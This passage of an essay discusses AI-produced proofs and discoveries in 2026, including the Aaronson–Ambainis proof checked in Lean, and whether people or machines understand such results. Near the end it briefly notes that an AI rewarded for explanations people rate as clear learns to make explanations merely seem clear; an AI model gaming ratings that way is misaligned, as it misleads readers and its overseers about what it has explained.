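Thurston also described his early work on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved a rapid series of theorems about them as a young man, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some were advising students to avoid it because he was solving all its open problems. He didn't think he had exhausted the subject. He had published his results in a dense style that few people could follow, and his colleagues needed his ways of thinking more than his theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and the field grew.

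This is a warning about any source that produces theorems faster than people can learn from them. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take one specialist nearly 14 years at a week each, though no one specialist could read them all.

But Thurston's account leaves out two gains that a result can bring even if nobody understands its proof. Mathematicians often prove that one statement would follow if another were true. Once somebody proves the second statement, the first becomes a theorem too. People who know the true answer can also stop looking in the wrong direction.

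### The machine proofs of 2026

The Jacobian conjecture was a question about maps made of polynomials, for example one that sends the point (x, y) to

(x + y², y)

The determinant of this map's derivatives is 1 everywhere, and the map's inverse, which sends (u, v) back to (u − v², v), is also made of polynomials. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has such an inverse whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture. In July 2026 an Anthropic employee announced that an AI system had found such a map, which shows that the conjecture is false. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

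An explicit example of this kind is easy to check, so nobody has to trust the machine. It would show that every attempted proof was bound to fail, but it would not by itself show what distinguishes the maps that have an inverse from those that don't. By Thurston's standard, the mathematics begins with understanding that difference.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a more demanding case because the answer is a long proof. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. It concerns a polynomial p of degree d that takes a string of n bits and gives a number between 0 and 1. The influence of bit *i* is the average squared change in p when that bit flips:

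Infᵢ = E[(p(x) − p(x with bit *i* flipped))²]

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture states that a polynomial of low degree d cannot vary a lot unless some bit has a substantial influence. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that if the variance is constant, some influence must be at least 1/poly(d). For example, suppose p is the average of 100 random bits. Flipping one bit changes p by 0.01, so each influence is only 0.0001, but the variance is also small, at 0.0025, because the bits tend to cancel out. If p is instead the first bit, the variance is 0.25 and that bit's influence is 1.

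This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after looking up T bits is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If some bit always has a substantial influence, an ordinary computer can look up that bit, put its value into the polynomial and repeat. After a moderate number of steps the polynomial barely varies on most inputs, and the computer can answer with its average. Quantum computers therefore have no exponential advantage in the number of lookups needed to answer yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that the conjecture implies this result long before anyone proved the conjecture, so its proof established the result too.

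Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, announced a proof on 6 November 2026. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports the company's account that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed the proof on the third day and then improved the result twice. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal version in Lean. David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it.

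Lean accepted the four final theorems without gaps or added assumptions, and two independent implementations repeated the check. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture Aaronson and Ambainis published, since a checker can certify a proof of the wrong statement. No machine checked the paper itself, and one of the theorems relies on a result by other mathematicians that nobody had formalised. As of early November, the paper had not been peer reviewed.

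Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which retells a TechCrunch report. He also writes that it rules out speedups most specialists never believed in. The result was therefore mostly what they expected, and Turturean says it is useful because it lets researchers stop working on that approach.

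They may learn more from the method. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* describes the key step as a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing strings of bits in a special way with the help of determinants. The proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Unlike the 200-terabyte proof, this proof has a central idea that people can name and trace to its sources. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August have read it, and the company quotes them as calling it a huge result. If anyone uses the pairing to prove something else, mathematics will have advanced in Thurston's sense too.

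Other results from the same months vary just as much. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes mixed feelings about a batch of OpenAI results that included a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. The batch also included what he calls a simple, easy-to-describe example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had been an open question for more than twenty years. Mathematicians can study such an example directly, even if they don't understand the search that found it.

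The Next Web reported that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from the unreleased model behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations. The manuscripts with a proof in Lean are in roughly the same position as the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and the others are less certain. The best-known open question about the Navier–Stokes equations is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. Engineers have managed without the answer for more than a century and would gain little from a bare yes or no. Mathematicians have wanted a proof largely for what it might reveal about turbulence, so a correct proof that nobody could follow would be unusually disappointing.

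Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, and they disagree even about when a machine has found something. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. According to James O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the agents spent 21 hours on a library of DNA sequences and found a repeating pattern around an enzyme that biologists already knew. Anthropic compared it to the pattern that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In a widely shared post that the head of Eli Lilly endorsed, one biologist objected that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part, and that the hard part is finding out what the enzyme does and making it do something useful. O'Donnell grants that narrowing down the candidates is valuable, which seems fair, but the candidates still have to be investigated.

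### Whether the machine can do the understanding

So far the question has been whether people understand. If a machine could understand a result, perhaps that would be enough.

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI. As a "computational microscope", it shows people something they could not otherwise observe, such as the motion of every atom in a simulated molecule. As a "resource of inspiration", it produces surprising results that people then explain and generalise, as Krenn did with Melvin's design. As an "agent of understanding", it would reach a new insight itself and pass it on. In 2022 they knew of no system that had done this.

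They also proposed a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about situations the lesson did not cover. If the referee can't tell which of them explains better, the teacher has scientific understanding. The idea comes from de Regt's criterion of intelligibility. A student who has learned the kinetic theory of gases should be able to say, without calculating, that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

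The test has the advantage that a machine can pass only if a person also comes to understand. It is less convincing as a definition of understanding, because a physicist who understands her subject perfectly but teaches badly would fail. A language model trained on every physics textbook might also pass on the kinetic theory by repeating explanations that people wrote. To rule this out, the referee would have to use a theory that appears in no textbook, and somebody would have to know that theory well enough to judge the answers.

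In Freeborn's 2026 account, whether a deep network understands something depends instead on what is inside the network. An agent has what he calls systematic understanding of some property of a system if it contains an internal model that follows real regularities, stable rules connect the model to the system, and the agent can use the model to predict the property reliably. A regularity is real if a finite description of it compresses the data better than listing them and supports predictions well above chance. A table of memorised weather maps would not qualify because it compresses nothing. A network that forecasts storms absent from its training data has presumably compressed something, so on this account it understands the weather to some degree.

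The same system can count as understanding under one account but not the other. AlphaFold 2 probably understands proteins a little by Freeborn's definition, but it can't explain anything to a student. A chatbot that recites a lesson well might satisfy a careless referee while lacking the internal model that Freeborn requires.

Freeborn's definition is also too broad for anyone who wants explanations. The link between a falling barometer and a storm is a real pattern, since knowing it shortens a description of the weather and improves forecasts. By his definition, a network that had learned only this pattern would have some systematic understanding of storms without understanding what causes them. Freeborn anticipates this objection by calling his account deliberately thin, and he doesn't claim that it is sufficient for understanding causes or mechanisms. He has shown that "understanding"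 can have a precise sense in which many deep networks qualify, and someone who cares about Hills's six abilities can accept this and still ask for those abilities.

Suppose a future machine met every condition, including the grasp of causes, but no person could follow it. Science already contains much that no individual understands. About a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in articles totaling well over ten thousand pages. Hardly anyone has mastered the whole proof. Mathematicians accept this because for each part there has been someone who understood it and could answer questions about it. Some mathematicians have worried for years about what will happen when the last of those people die.

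A machine might take the place of the missing expert if people could question it and follow its answers. They could then learn what it understands piece by piece, as they would from a colleague. If they couldn't follow the answers, the machine would be an oracle with an excellent record. Douglas and Bird could still call the result progress, but Krenn could not, because he wants physicists to understand physics.

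### Machines that write readable models

A machine doesn't have to explain its own workings if what it produces is a model people can read. Neuroscience offers an early version of this. In 2020 Jakob Macke, a computational neuroscientist at Tübingen, and his colleagues published a method for fitting mechanistic models such as Hodgkin and Huxley's account of the nerve impulse. Researchers usually know the form of the equations but not the constants θ that suit a particular cell. The method picks values of θ at random, simulates the cell and stores the result x, over and over. A network learns from these pairs to estimate

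p(θ | x)

which is the probability of each set of constants given a recording. The researchers then give it a recording from a real cell. The network is opaque, but they can check its suggestions by putting the constants back into the equations and seeing whether the simulated cell behaves like the real one.

When Macke's group applied the method to a small circuit of nerve cells in a crab's stomach, they found that very different constants could produce almost the same rhythm. They learned from a readable model that the circuit can work in many ways, which may be more interesting than a single answer, since animals differ and their cells keep changing.

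In that work, people wrote the equations and the machine filled in the numbers. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), by Castro, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, went further. It used a language model and an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's to write short computer programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies learning which option brings a reward. The programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written by hand, and a person could read them as hypotheses about how the animal learns.

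This is the most attractive answer to Krenn's worry because the researchers gave up neither accuracy nor readability. But the animals chose among only a few options, whereas a program for protein folding might be thousands of lines long. Someone could also read every line of a program without seeing why it works, just as one can check each step of a proof and miss the idea behind it. And a program that predicts a rat's choices may not be the procedure the rat's brain uses, so researchers would still have to run the usual experiments.

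### Results that stay illegible

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that such translations may become rare. Legibility here means how well people can follow, check and use a result. It differs from interpretability, because researchers could understand a network thoroughly and still not understand the theory it produced. The essay's main reason for concern is that the biggest scientific advances, such as germ theory and quantum mechanics, have changed the concepts of science. People took a generation or more to get used to such changes, but AI systems might make them within months. If the systems worked mainly with each other, they would also have no reason to stay close to human concepts.

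To use a discovery, people need instructions and a test they can understand, but they don't need to understand the theory behind it. Doctors prescribe metformin, for example, although researchers still dispute its mechanism. The essay mentions metformin, yet it claims that discoveries people cannot interpret cannot be deployed. That claim is more plausible for results that consist only of a theory. If a machine produced a new account of consciousness in concepts that no one could learn, it is hard to say what anyone would do with it.

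The essay proposes new archives for machine-made findings and AI systems that explain results instead of producing them. Krenn similarly hopes that tools, possibly AI tools, will break incomprehensible solutions into manageable pieces. Hall and Vold, in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, want people to treat AI as a teacher and learn new ways of thinking from it, as well as use its results. Go players' experience gives this some support, though a student can try out an idea in a game within minutes.

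If an AI system is rewarded for explanations that people rate as clear, it will learn to make its explanations seem clear. A popular account that leaves out the difficult part often seems clearer than a correct one. It would be better to score the system by what its readers can do afterwards, for example whether mathematicians who have read its account of a proof can prove a related theorem. This is slow and expensive, but it measures roughly what Thurston cared about.

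### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who use AI may produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. A scientist with a good predictive tool may believe she understands a phenomenon more deeply than she does. She may also believe she is considering every testable hypothesis when she is considering only those the tool can test. And she may treat the tool as neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and collected its data.

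In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to write out how the devices work. Most people lowered their ratings after trying. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented phenomena, such as a rock that glows. People said they understood a phenomenon better if they had read that scientists had explained it, even though they had not seen the explanation. The effect went away when they read that the explanation was secret. People apparently count knowledge as partly their own when they think they could get access to it.

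One can reply that scientists have always relied on other people's knowledge. A biologist who uses an electron microscope may know little about electron optics, and Sullivan's example of the factorial program shows that such ignorance can be harmless. If relying on other people's results always produced a dangerous illusion, modern science would have failed long before AI. Also, most of the experiments tested members of the public who had no training in the subject and nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence about specialists.

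The reply works when someone holds the knowledge, as when the biologist can ask a physicist about her microscope. With an opaque network, people may feel they have the same access to an explanation even though none exists, and Sloman and Rabb's results suggest that people are not good at telling the difference unless someone points it out. Messeri and Crockett's argument is mostly about what could happen, and nobody has yet measured how often it happens to working scientists.

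As a simple way to start, a meteorologist could write down how she expects a hurricane to change, and why, before running a weather network on a colder Atlantic. If she can't, or if the forecast keeps surprising her, she has learned how much she herself understands about the hurricane.
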